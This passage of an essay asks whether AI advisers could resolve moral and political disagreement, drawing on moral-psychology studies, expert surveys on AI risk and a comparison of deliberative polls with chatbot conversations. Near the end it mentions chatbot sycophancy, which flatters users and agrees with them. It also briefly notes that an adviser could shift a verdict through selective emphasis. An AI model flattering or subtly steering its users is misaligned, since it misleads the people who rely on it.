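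People who had written about the executive rated chief executives 2.71 for vulnerability, against 2.40 in the control group. They also judged her behaviour less wrong, rating it 3.85 on a seven-point scale, against the control group's 4.34. Dolan reports that writing about the homeless man made her behaviour seem significantly more wrong, but in the earlier paper that group's average was 4.38, almost the same as the control group's. That group also didn't rate homeless people as significantly more vulnerable than the control group did, probably because nearly everyone already thought they were very vulnerable.

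So changing how vulnerable someone seems can change a verdict. It is less clear that this works by changing a factual belief, since the researchers told nobody anything new about the executive. People asked to think about how a woman alone near a dark garage might come to harm may also have decided that she hurried because she was afraid. That would excuse her whether or not they thought of chief executives as victims. An AI adviser could change its user's verdict the same way, by dwelling on one person's troubles without correcting any mistakes.

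In the University at Buffalo School of Management's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026), Goya-Tocchetto suggests that efforts to reduce political conflict may do better to address perceptions of vulnerability than to change people's values, which "aren't that different to begin with". This would support the hope that AI advisers could settle political disputes, but only if the values really are so similar and evidence can correct perceptions of vulnerability.

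### Evidence that the weights differ

Moral foundations researchers have long doubted that harm alone can explain moral judgement. In 2015, Graham asked how people could disagree so much if they shared a single template for moral judgement. Assumptions of vulnerability are meant to answer that question. He and his colleagues have also argued that judgements about purity show that moral concerns are distinct. According to *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, an article critical of moral foundations theory, Haidt and Graham complained that liberals fail to recognise loyalty, respect for superiors and sexual restraint as moral principles.

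Womick and colleagues reply that the moral foundations overlap too much to be separate mechanisms. In the foundations researchers' own data, loyalty and authority correlate at 0.88. But whether or not loyalty has its own mechanism, an AI adviser could settle every fact about a flag burning without changing how much either side values loyalty.

Some evidence for different weights comes from studies that weren't designed to defend either theory. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* describes two studies that varied which group the questions were about. Conservatives still cared more than liberals about loyalty, authority and purity when the questions concerned a politically moderate group, which suggests a real difference in values. But the usual finding that liberals care more about preventing harm reversed when the questions concerned conservatives.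 People on both sides seem to care more about their own side. If so, telling them how much the other side suffers may have less effect than Goya-Tocchetto hopes, because they may accept the facts but give them less weight.

The two sides can also weigh harm itself differently. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research on moral dilemmas, in which people typically must choose whether to do something objectionable to get a better result. In three studies with American and British participants, liberals' judgements were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives', but the two groups did not differ in their sensitivity to moral rules.

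The gap in values is nonetheless smaller than people think. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, moral foundations researchers asked people to answer their questionnaire as a typical liberal or conservative would. People got the direction of the differences right but exaggerated their size. An adviser could correct this, since what conservatives value is a factual question. Conservatives and liberals would still disagree about the flag, but they might think better of each other.

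### A fetus, a police officer and the Bible

Womick and colleagues say that assumptions of vulnerability are relevant to morality without being moral themselves. They criticise moral foundations theory as circular because it uses people's judgements about sex and religion to measure the purity foundation, then uses that foundation to explain those judgements. Their own questionnaire has a milder version of the problem. To mistreat someone is to treat them badly or wrongly, so judging who is vulnerable to mistreatment requires some view of how people ought to treat them. Only the question about being harmed avoids this, though people may still disagree about what counts as a harm.

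Conservatives, for example, rated four-week-old fetuses as more vulnerable to harm than liberals did. Liberals know that an abortion ends the fetus's life, so they presumably gave lower ratings because they think that ending its life at that stage doesn't victimise anyone. An adviser could tell both sides that a four-week-old fetus has no brain capable of feeling pain, and this might persuade someone who opposes early abortion because they think it hurts the fetus. It would not persuade someone who believes that the fetus has a soul, or that it loses the life it would have had. The belief about the soul is arguably factual, but no adviser could check it. Whether the loss of a future life makes abortion wrong is a question of value that closely resembles the original dispute.

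How vulnerable police officers are is a much more factual question. An adviser could report how often people attack officers, how many die on duty, and how these figures compare with those for other dangerous jobs. Liberals or conservatives may well be wrong about these numbers, and correcting them could bring their ratings closer together.

Agreeing on the facts would not always bring liberals and conservatives to the same verdict. Suppose a city is considering a rule that officers must wait longer before they shoot, and the advisers agree that over ten years it would save the lives of 10 suspects but lead to the deaths of 2 officers. Someone who counts every life equally will support the rule, but someone who gives an officer's life more than five times the weight of a suspect's, perhaps because officers are there to protect others, will oppose it. People can also disagree about what counts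 as "mistreatment". In one of the researchers' scenarios, a judge fires two state troopers for using excessive force on an aggressive teenager. Whether the troopers are victims depends on how much force they were entitled to use, and injury statistics cannot settle that question.

The Bible is the hardest of the three to treat as a factual case. The researchers asked 396 people to rate how vulnerable and how alive various things were, again on five-point scales.

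| | Vulnerable | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| A baby and a five-year-old | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| The Bible and the American flag | 2.38 | 1.40 |
| A frying pan and a block of concrete | 1.36 | 1.06 |

People rated the Bible and the flag as considerably more vulnerable than a frying pan, but hardly more alive. Conservatives rated these sacred objects higher than liberals did on both vulnerability and being alive, which Womick and colleagues take as evidence that people literally believe the objects are vulnerable. But in their own analysis, the belief that the objects are alive accounts for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable (0.07 out of 0.26). The rest could reflect a worry that other people will desecrate them. Anyone can see that desecration happens, so that worry depends on the moral judgment that desecration is bad.

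Burning a Bible can also upset believers, and an adviser could estimate how many. Some Christians believe that it grieves God, which an adviser can't test. If believers objected only because it upsets them, they should have no complaint about someone who burns a Bible alone and never tells anyone.

### Supposing that nobody is hurt

Researchers can ask people to assume different facts, even though they can't make a Bible burning harmless. The developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb did this in experiments published in 1991, and people's moral verdicts changed with the facts they were asked to assume. For instance, someone who condemns spanking because they think it only causes pain might accept it if asked to suppose that it keeps children out of serious danger.

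Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, found no such effect. Liberals and conservatives answered questions about morality while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country, and their answers did not differ significantly. Their judgements of a government that violated a minority's rights also did not depend on which country it governed. But changing the country doesn't change any one belief about what the act does. Someone who objects to violating a minority's rights has no obvious reason to object less when the government is Iran's.

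The best-known attempt to describe a harmless act that people still condemn is a story Haidt used in interviews. Julie and Mark, adult siblings, have sex once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say it was wrong, even after an interviewer reminds them that no harm was done. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding". Their response seems to show that facts about harm don't affect some moral judgments.

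In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) had 24 students rate how believable they found several of the story's claims, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 to the claim that the relationship wouldn't suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

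In a second study, an interviewer told students that "no harm has occurred or will occur". None of those who had condemned the siblings changed their verdict. Most withdrew the reasons they had given, and 15 of the 21 who disapproved chose an option saying they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. They looked dumbfounded, yet all 21 still believed that somebody would suffer. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured to or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the act were harmless.

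Royzman and colleagues then checked whether any of 53 students had no reason to object. Only 14 believed both that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it hurts someone. Ten of these said what the siblings did was fine. Of the other four, one changed her verdict, one gave up the principle, one said he had only meant to describe what most people think, and one still condemned the siblings but admitted this was inconsistent.

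When an adviser tells its principal that a policy is harmless, the principal could politely stop giving reasons, as people did with the interviewer, but still believe the policy is harmful and judge it wrong. To find out whether the facts are settled, the adviser would have to ask what the principal now expects the policy to do.

The study also complicates the claim that everyone judges by harm. Of the 53 students, 42% said that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody is harmed. When asked why, about seven in ten of them mentioned bad consequences in general, such as what would happen if people stopped following the norm. These students may therefore be defending the norm on factual grounds, but evidence that one case is harmless would not address those grounds.

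### Beliefs that follow the verdict

The students may have condemned the siblings because they expected harm, or expected harm because they had already condemned them. Royzman and colleagues allow for the second possibility, citing research by Gray and others which found that people quickly and automatically infer harm from wrongdoing. If so, correcting the students' belief about harm would not remove the condemnation that produced it.

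The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested the reverse direction in studies published in 2013, which Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Liu and Ditto asked more than 1,500 people whether the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms were each right or wrong regardless of the consequences, and then asked what the consequences were. On all four issues, the more wrong people thought something was in itself, the more drawbacks and the fewer benefits they expected it to have. Few people thought a policy was wrong but effective, or right but harmful.

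This could happen if people misunderstood the first question and let the consequences influence their answer. So Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment in which people read an essay arguing either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit. The essays changed both people's moral views and their factual beliefs. Readers of the second essay, for example, became more inclined to think that the death penalty kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime.

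Guess and Coppock's experiments show that factual beliefs also influence moral verdicts, since evidence about deterrence changed conservatives' support for the death penalty. An adviser that corrects a belief should therefore change some verdicts, but fewer than if people had always formed their beliefs before their verdicts. Liu and Ditto's experiment also gives an adviser a practical reason to leave the ends to its principal, because arguing for a moral view, even without saying anything false, could distort the principal's beliefs about the facts.

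People can adjust their principles as well. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes an experiment in which liberals decided whether to sacrifice one man to save 100 others. They were less willing to sacrifice a Black man to save members of the New York Philharmonic than a White man to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra, and when the man was Black they appealed to the principle that killing is never justified. In a similar study, conservatives forgave unintended civilian deaths more readily when American forces caused them than when Iraqi forces did.

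A principal who loses a factual argument could thus switch to a moral principle that supports the same verdict. But someone who applies a principle only when it suits them is making a reasoning error, so a disagreement that depends on that error isn't fundamental. An adviser could point out the inconsistency without taking a side by asking the principal to judge the case with the two groups reversed.

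*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence didn't support. For example, loyalty might seem like a good reason to believe that a friend on trial is innocent. A principal who thinks this way could understand an adviser's evidence and still decline to believe it as a matter of conscience.

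### Skilled reasoners

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, found that people who are better at reasoning are more prone to this. They gave people a small table of results and asked what it showed, which is harder to work out than it looks. Suppose that crime fell in 220 cities with a gun ban and rose in 80, while among cities without a ban it fell in 100 and rose in 20. The ban seems to work if one looks only at the 220. But crime fell in 73% of the cities with a ban and 83% of those without one, so the cities without a ban did better.

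When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better than others. When the same numbers were about a gun ban, answers split along political lines, and more widely among those who were good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled reasoners use their skill selectively, to reach the answer that fits their politics.

Later evidence is mixed. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* followed the same procedure and found motivated reasoning, but did not find that it was worse among people who were good with numbers. Kahan objected to calling this a failed replication. In emails published in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (Gelman 2018), he pointed out that the newer study differed from his in sample size and in how widely participants varied in numeracy and ideology. The finding that politics affects how people read data is therefore better supported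 than the finding that skill makes the effect worse.

If Kahan is right, an AI system that helps its users reason more skilfully could widen political disagreement, because they would ask it to look for flaws only in results they disliked. An adviser that worked out the percentages every time, whether the table was about skin cream or guns, would at least not add to the disagreement. Its users would still have to trust it when they disliked its answer.

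### Paying people to be right

All of this assumes that people believe what they tell researchers. Two experiments published in 2015 by the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues cast doubt on this. Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions that reflect well or badly on a party, such as whether the deficit rose under a particular president. Bullock and colleagues offered some people small payments for correct answers and, in one arrangement, also for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties.

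Apparently many people had answered to support their party, and either knew the right answer or knew that they didn't have one. Payment may also have led some of them to guess what the researchers considered correct, so the paid answers aren't a perfect record of belief. But a small sum probably wouldn't have had so much effect if people had been sure of their original answers.

This makes an adviser's work easier, because people who only pretend to believe something don't need much persuading, but it also reduces how much the adviser can accomplish. Suppose 70% of one party and 30% of the other say that crime has risen, but the figures become 55% and 45% when respondents are paid for correct answers. The adviser has a gap of 10 points to close instead of 40. If the two parties were just as far apart on prison sentences all along, their beliefs about crime explain less of that disagreement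 than the original survey suggested.

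## Experts on the risks of AI

The dispute over the risks of AI is newer than the disputes over abortion and policing, and more of it seems to be about facts. Hardly anyone wants AI to wipe out humanity, but experts disagree enormously about how likely that is. If they disagree mostly about facts, AI advisers should be able to settle this dispute more easily than one about burning the Bible.

### Sorting the arguments

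*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) estimated how much of the dispute over AI risk is about facts by comparing arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. The study covered nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, released between 2018 and March 2026.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third compared the two summaries and wrote a final one. The models used the same process to break each guest's case into conclusions and premises, adding any unstated premises that the argument needed. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. For example, "AI will make many jobs go away" is a forecast, while "Automation produces wealth gaps and opportunity gaps" is a causal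 claim.

Koçak and colleagues then paired some guests' optimistic conclusions with other guests' pessimistic ones, whether or not the guests had met, on three topics: existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity), jobs, and AI companionship. They used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair and, if not, to look for premises that contradicted each other. They also used them to check whether settling one contradiction would remove another. A contradiction that doesn't depend on any other is a "root" of the disagreement.

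| Share of roots | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definitions | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Causal claims, forecasts and current facts all belong to the factual part of a dispute. Together they account for 85% of the roots of disagreement about existential risk, 93% about jobs and 60% about companionship.

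Guests on this podcast talk more about science and technology than about values, which could explain some of this. But values make up 17% of the premises in the existential risk pairs and only 11% of the roots, so the guests disagree about values less than expected from how often they raise them. The gap is larger for current facts, which make up 39% of the premises and 19% of the roots. The guests mostly disagree about what AI will do and why.

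Values matter more in the companionship debate, where they account for 30% of the roots and a third of all contradictions. However, that comparison used only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, and neither share is clearly higher than the 26% of premises that concern values.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair on existential risk is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that developers can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. The models found seven contradictions between their arguments, three of which were root contradictions.

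LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about the risks of AI partly because they expect it to develop differently. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, reaching something like a cat's intelligence before a person's, so that developers can add safeguards along the way. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving until they modify themselves, in a world that also contains people who want to misuse them. LeCun also thinks good AI systems could stop rogue ones, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential failure would leave no second chance. LeCun argues from history that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy would reply that those people could learn from their mistakes.

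The other four contradictions depend on whether progress will be gradual. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades, while Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. If they agreed about how AI will develop, they would probably agree about which comparison fits.

### Values that nobody mentions

People often leave out values they take for granted, so a search of transcripts could miss the values that divide them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recover unstated premises, which make up 42.5% of the value premises they found. But the models add only what an argument needs to reach its conclusion. In this pair of arguments, the models added one premise, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and neither argument contains a value premise.

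Koçak and colleagues write that Yampolskiy and LeCun both treat human extinction as unacceptable. That is surely true, but it doesn't tell us how large a risk of extinction either would accept in return for what AI might do for medicine or living standards. The two men's conclusions leave open whether they differ on this. Someone who thought a small permanent risk was worth running could agree with Yampolskiy that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and with LeCun that the risk is manageable. By the researchers' own test, the two conclusions may be compatible.

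Counting roots also doesn't measure how much each one matters. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The models found four roots in their disagreement. Two are causal questions about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will find new jobs without government help. The other two are value questions about whether the transition is desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether a change that benefits people on average can still be an emergency. This even split doesn't help us predict whether Dalio would drop his objection if advisers settled both causal questions in Altman's favour. He might still think that the workers who suffer in the meantime deserve an emergency plan.

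The forecasts in people's arguments may not be what predicts their positions. In a survey of economists by Fuchs and colleagues, the economists' values predicted their support for the minimum wage, even though their arguments about it probably relied on plenty of forecasts.

The use of language models is a smaller problem. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against the models' summaries, not the original interviews, and didn't check how the models sorted the contradictions. On existential risk, the two models that worked separately both found 74% of the conflicts in the final list, and when they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. Errors on this scale could move the 11% for values by several points but probably wouldn't make values the main source of disagreement.

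The choice of podcast guests may matter more. Koçak and colleagues limit their claim to experts and people close to them. A truck driver or a priest might object to AI for reasons that seldom come up on a technology podcast.

### Eight weeks of discussion

In a second reply to the worry about unstated values, Koçak and colleagues point to a study in which experts on opposite sides talked to each other directly and still seemed to disagree more about causes and forecasts than about morals. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

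The institute recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

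The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously.

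Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments. But they started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a theorem by Robert Aumann that rules out disagreement between perfectly rational people who know each other's estimates, but only if they started with identical assumptions.

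Other collaborations between opponents have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

The study only weakly supports Koçak and colleagues' reply. The institute chose people who disagreed about a probability and asked them to explain the difference. Values can't directly explain why one person says 0.1% and another says 25%, so the study was likely to find a factual dispute whatever the participants valued.

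### Questions with answers by 2030

Participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two groups closer together. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

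If the answer were yes, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%, and the concerned participants' median would be 25%. If it were no, the medians would be 0.10% and about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

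Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the forecast is now p, and let q be the chance that it will later rise to x or higher. Then

q × x ≤ p, so q ≤ p/x.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance of raising it to the concerned group's 20%. If sceptics had thought that some test by 2030 would probably persuade them, they would have had to start with a higher forecast.

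This limit doesn't explain why the concerned group moved so little, because their forecasts had plenty of room to fall. They would have moved a long way if they had learned whether highly respected alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would change their minds about the risk by 2030. The median concerned forecast would be 6% if the researchers did and 32% if they didn't. The median sceptic would stay at 0.10% either way, so evidence that persuades one side may not matter to the other.

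The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. They disagreed largely about timing, so waiting is the most reliable way to find out who is right.

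### Factual disputes that outlast the decision

Even an entirely factual dispute can be impossible to settle before someone has to act. The economist Paul Krugman said on a podcast that robots weren't taking all our jobs. The investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that AI would displace few workers in the next five years and many more after that. Statisticians can measure how many jobs have gone so far, and they will be able to check Lee's prediction later. But a government that waits for the result before paying for retraining will be too late to help the workers who lose their jobs in the meantime.

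Disagreements about existential risk are even harder to settle with evidence. Koçak and colleagues describe the three roots of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy as researchable, and developers can observe whether AI is improving gradually. But if Yampolskiy is right that there is no second chance, nobody will have conclusive proof that a superintelligent system can escape control until one does. Years without a catastrophe would favour LeCun only weakly, since Yampolskiy could say that nobody had built the dangerous systems yet. An AI adviser might shorten the wait by running experiments or making better forecasts, but it might still have only a probability to offer when the person it advises had to decide.

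Until then, people can't use the two sides' forecasting records so far to decide whom to believe about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The questions came from a 2022 tournament, from which the institute had recruited its sceptics. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

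The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, especially the superforecasters. That is some evidence that the sceptics expected AI to develop too slowly, but by their own account it shouldn't change their view of the risk much. In 2023 the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. Most of the questions in that study won't have answers until 2030, and the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how far a good record by then should make us trust a forecast for 2100.

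### Acting on different probabilities

People don't always need to agree on a probability to agree on what to do. The sceptics gave a median chance of 1% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the concerned group gave 32%. One sceptic wrote that the policy response to a 1% chance should be the same as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If others on both sides think the same way, the two groups agree on what to do despite their large factual disagreement.

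Whether they do depends on what they would give up to reduce the risk. Suppose that a pause in AI development would halve the risk, and that someone considers the disaster R times as bad as the pause. If the probability of disaster without a pause is p, this person supports the pause when

p/2 × R > 1, or equivalently p > 2/R.

Someone with an R of 1,000 supports the pause if p is above 0.2%, so a sceptic and a concerned participant who both have this R will agree. If both have an R of 20, perhaps because they think a pause would delay cures for many diseases, each will support it only if p is above 10%, so they will disagree.

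Suppose the sceptic has an R of 1,000 and the concerned participant has an R of 20. Both support the pause when the sceptic puts the probability at 1% and the concerned participant puts it at 32%. If their advisers then persuade both that the probability is 5%, the sceptic will still support the pause, but the concerned participant will now oppose it. Their different estimates had hidden a disagreement about how much to give up for safety.

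## Citizens informed by deliberation and by chatbots

The forecasters in the AI risk study already knew a lot about their subject, and weeks of discussion barely changed their minds. Most citizens know far less about the policies they vote on, so an AI adviser could change their opinions much more. It is less clear whether better-informed citizens would also agree more often. Researchers have studied this with statistical simulations, organised discussions among citizens and, more recently, chatbots.

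### Simulating an informed electorate

Statistical simulations use surveys to predict what people would think if they kept the same background but knew as much as the best informed. For two groups, such as renters and homeowners, a simple equation for this is

support = a + b × K + c × G + d × K × G.

K is a person's knowledge, from 0 (least informed) to 1 (best informed). G is 1 for renters and 0 for homeowners. Researchers estimate a, b, c and d from the survey, then set K to 1 for everyone and recalculate each person's support.

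The gap between the two groups is c + d × K, so knowledge can widen or narrow it. Suppose c is 10 percentage points and K averages 0.5 in both groups. If d is 20, the gap grows from 20 points to 30 when everyone is fully informed. If d is −10, the gap shrinks from 5 points to zero.

In 1996 the political scientist Larry Bartels applied a method of this kind to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a person's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but Bartels estimated that incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better, and Democrats almost 2 points better, than they would have if voters had been fully informed.

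Bartels, in *The Irrational Electorate*, later described people's votes as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. This suggests that information could widen the gaps between groups. Suppose that 60% of renters and 40% of homeowners vote Democratic. If ignorance only makes votes more random, and these figures are halfway to a coin flip, full information would change them to 70% and 30%, doubling the gap. Real changes wouldn't be this neat, because ignorance also favoured particular candidates. But when researchers extended the method to include turnout, they also found that more information would mostly strengthen people's existing leanings.

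Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, simulated how respondents to surveys in 1988 and 1992 would have answered policy questions if they had been better informed. Althaus found that polls often misrepresent the mix of opinions in a society because some social groups know much more about politics than others. If a poll shows two groups agreeing about a tax, one group may have a settled opinion while the other is mostly guessing.

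These simulations typically measure how informed voters are with general questions about politicians and how government works, so a "fully informed" voter may still be wrong about a particular policy. Bartels points out that people who are well informed in this sense are often the most prone to partisan mistakes. In 1988, for example, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Some of them may have given that answer just to support their party, as many people did in the experiments that paid for correct answers.

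Well-informed people are also more likely to know their party's positions. During the 2000 presidential campaign, news coverage and advertising focused on a proposal to partly privatise Social Security, the public pension system. By election day, voters' opinions of the proposal closely matched their choice of candidate. According to Bartels, the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that few people had changed their vote over the issue. Most had learned their candidate's position and adopted it. If a simulation predicts that informed Democrats and Republicans would disagree more about pensions, the reason could therefore be that they had mainly learned which side to take. An AI adviser that explained the proposal without mentioning the candidates might have a different effect.

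### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll. Organisers recruit a random, representative sample of citizens and ask what they think of a set of policy proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the original questions again. When researchers used both a deliberative poll and a simulation to estimate the informed opinions of the same people, the results were broadly similar.

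In the 2019 deliberative poll America in One Room, 523 participants considered proposals such as paying public university tuition for students who can't afford it and giving every adult $1,000 a month. Polls under the same name covered climate and energy in 2021 and voting reform in 2022.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) reanalysed data from these three polls and from a 2023 poll about AI chatbots. Deliberation brought people's answers closer together. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points across the compared questions. The standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of their spread, fell by 0.13.

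These changes are small. If Democrats averaged 7 on a proposal and Republicans averaged 4, narrowing the gap by 0.31 would leave them 2.69 points apart and probably still on opposite sides of the midpoint. Some proposals may have seen larger changes than the average, but the averages are not evidence that a well-run discussion removes most party disagreement.

Deliberation also seems to work better on some issues than others. Hewitt and colleagues say it can reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, which they contrast with symbolic issues tied to people's identities. This makes sense if deliberation works partly by supplying facts. An expert can explain what a tax credit costs and who receives it, but has less to tell people who disagree about burning the flag. The fall of 0.31 points also excludes immigration, one of the most divisive issues in American politics, which Hewitt and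 colleagues left out because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

People can also come to agree for reasons other than learning the same facts. *Deliberative Distortions?* discusses the worries that participants will move towards the views of the richer, better-educated or male members of their group, and that a group will move further towards whichever side it started on. Either change could take people away from what they would think with unlimited information and time. In the first case, the poll would look like a success because their opinions would become more alike.

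Even without these distortions, a deliberative poll can't separate the effect of learning the facts from the effect of meeting opponents. Someone who opposes cash grants may soften after reading about their effects, or after a pleasant conversation with someone who needs a grant. An AI adviser can supply the reading and answer questions, but it doesn't bring the person it advises face to face with people who disagree.

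### Sixty-five proposals and six chatbots

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots affect opinions the same way deliberation does. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each a topic from the four deliberative polls, which together supplied 65 proposals on 12 topics. Participants rated the proposals on their topic and then talked to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

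The researchers encouraged participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and did not instruct the chatbot to persuade anyone. Conversations about the proposals lasted about 10 minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views. The average person's ratings moved by 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots.

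Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change in support for each proposal with the change in the original deliberative poll. Support tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it had after deliberation. There was no such pattern in the control group, so participants must have been responding to the discussion of the topic and not just to using a chatbot.

Chatbots and deliberation had different effects on disagreement, however.

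| Change on a 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of views (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on political proposals, +0.10 on chatbot proposals |
| Gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03, not statistically significant |

Deliberation and chatbots can move average opinion in the same direction while having opposite effects on the spread of opinion. Suppose one person rates a proposal 3 and another rates it 7. If deliberation moves them to 5 and 7, the average rises from 5 to 6 and they end up closer together. If a chatbot moves them to 3.5 and 8.5, the average also rises to 6, but they end up further apart. A government that wanted to know whether informed citizens would support the proposal might get the same answer from both methods, even though only deliberation had reduced the disagreement.

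The rise in spread is weaker evidence against chatbots than it looks. It was statistically significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversations, but it didn't differ significantly from the change in the control group. The p-value was 0.07, so a difference this large would turn up about 7% of the time even if discussing the proposals had no effect on spread. Some of the rise might come from asking people the same questions twice. The finding that chatbots didn't reduce the party gap doesn't depend on this comparison.

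Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them, might explain the lack of convergence. But the gap between the parties hardly changed, and it should have grown if the chatbots had mainly pushed Democrats and Republicans towards their own parties' positions. Any increase in spread must therefore have been almost entirely among people of the same party or among independents.

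The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked talking to DeepSeek's model much more than to GPT-5. The effects may have been similar because all six conveyed much the same information, or because they share a political slant. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier research that found strong correlations between the political biases of different models.

Half of the 12 topics concerned how chatbots should behave. The rest included proposals to end emissions from coal by 2035 and to build new kinds of nuclear plant, according to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*. These are mostly questions about what will work and what it will cost. Advisers should produce agreement on such questions more easily than on abortion or the death penalty, so it is discouraging that the party gap didn't narrow.

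### Flattery and forgotten considerations

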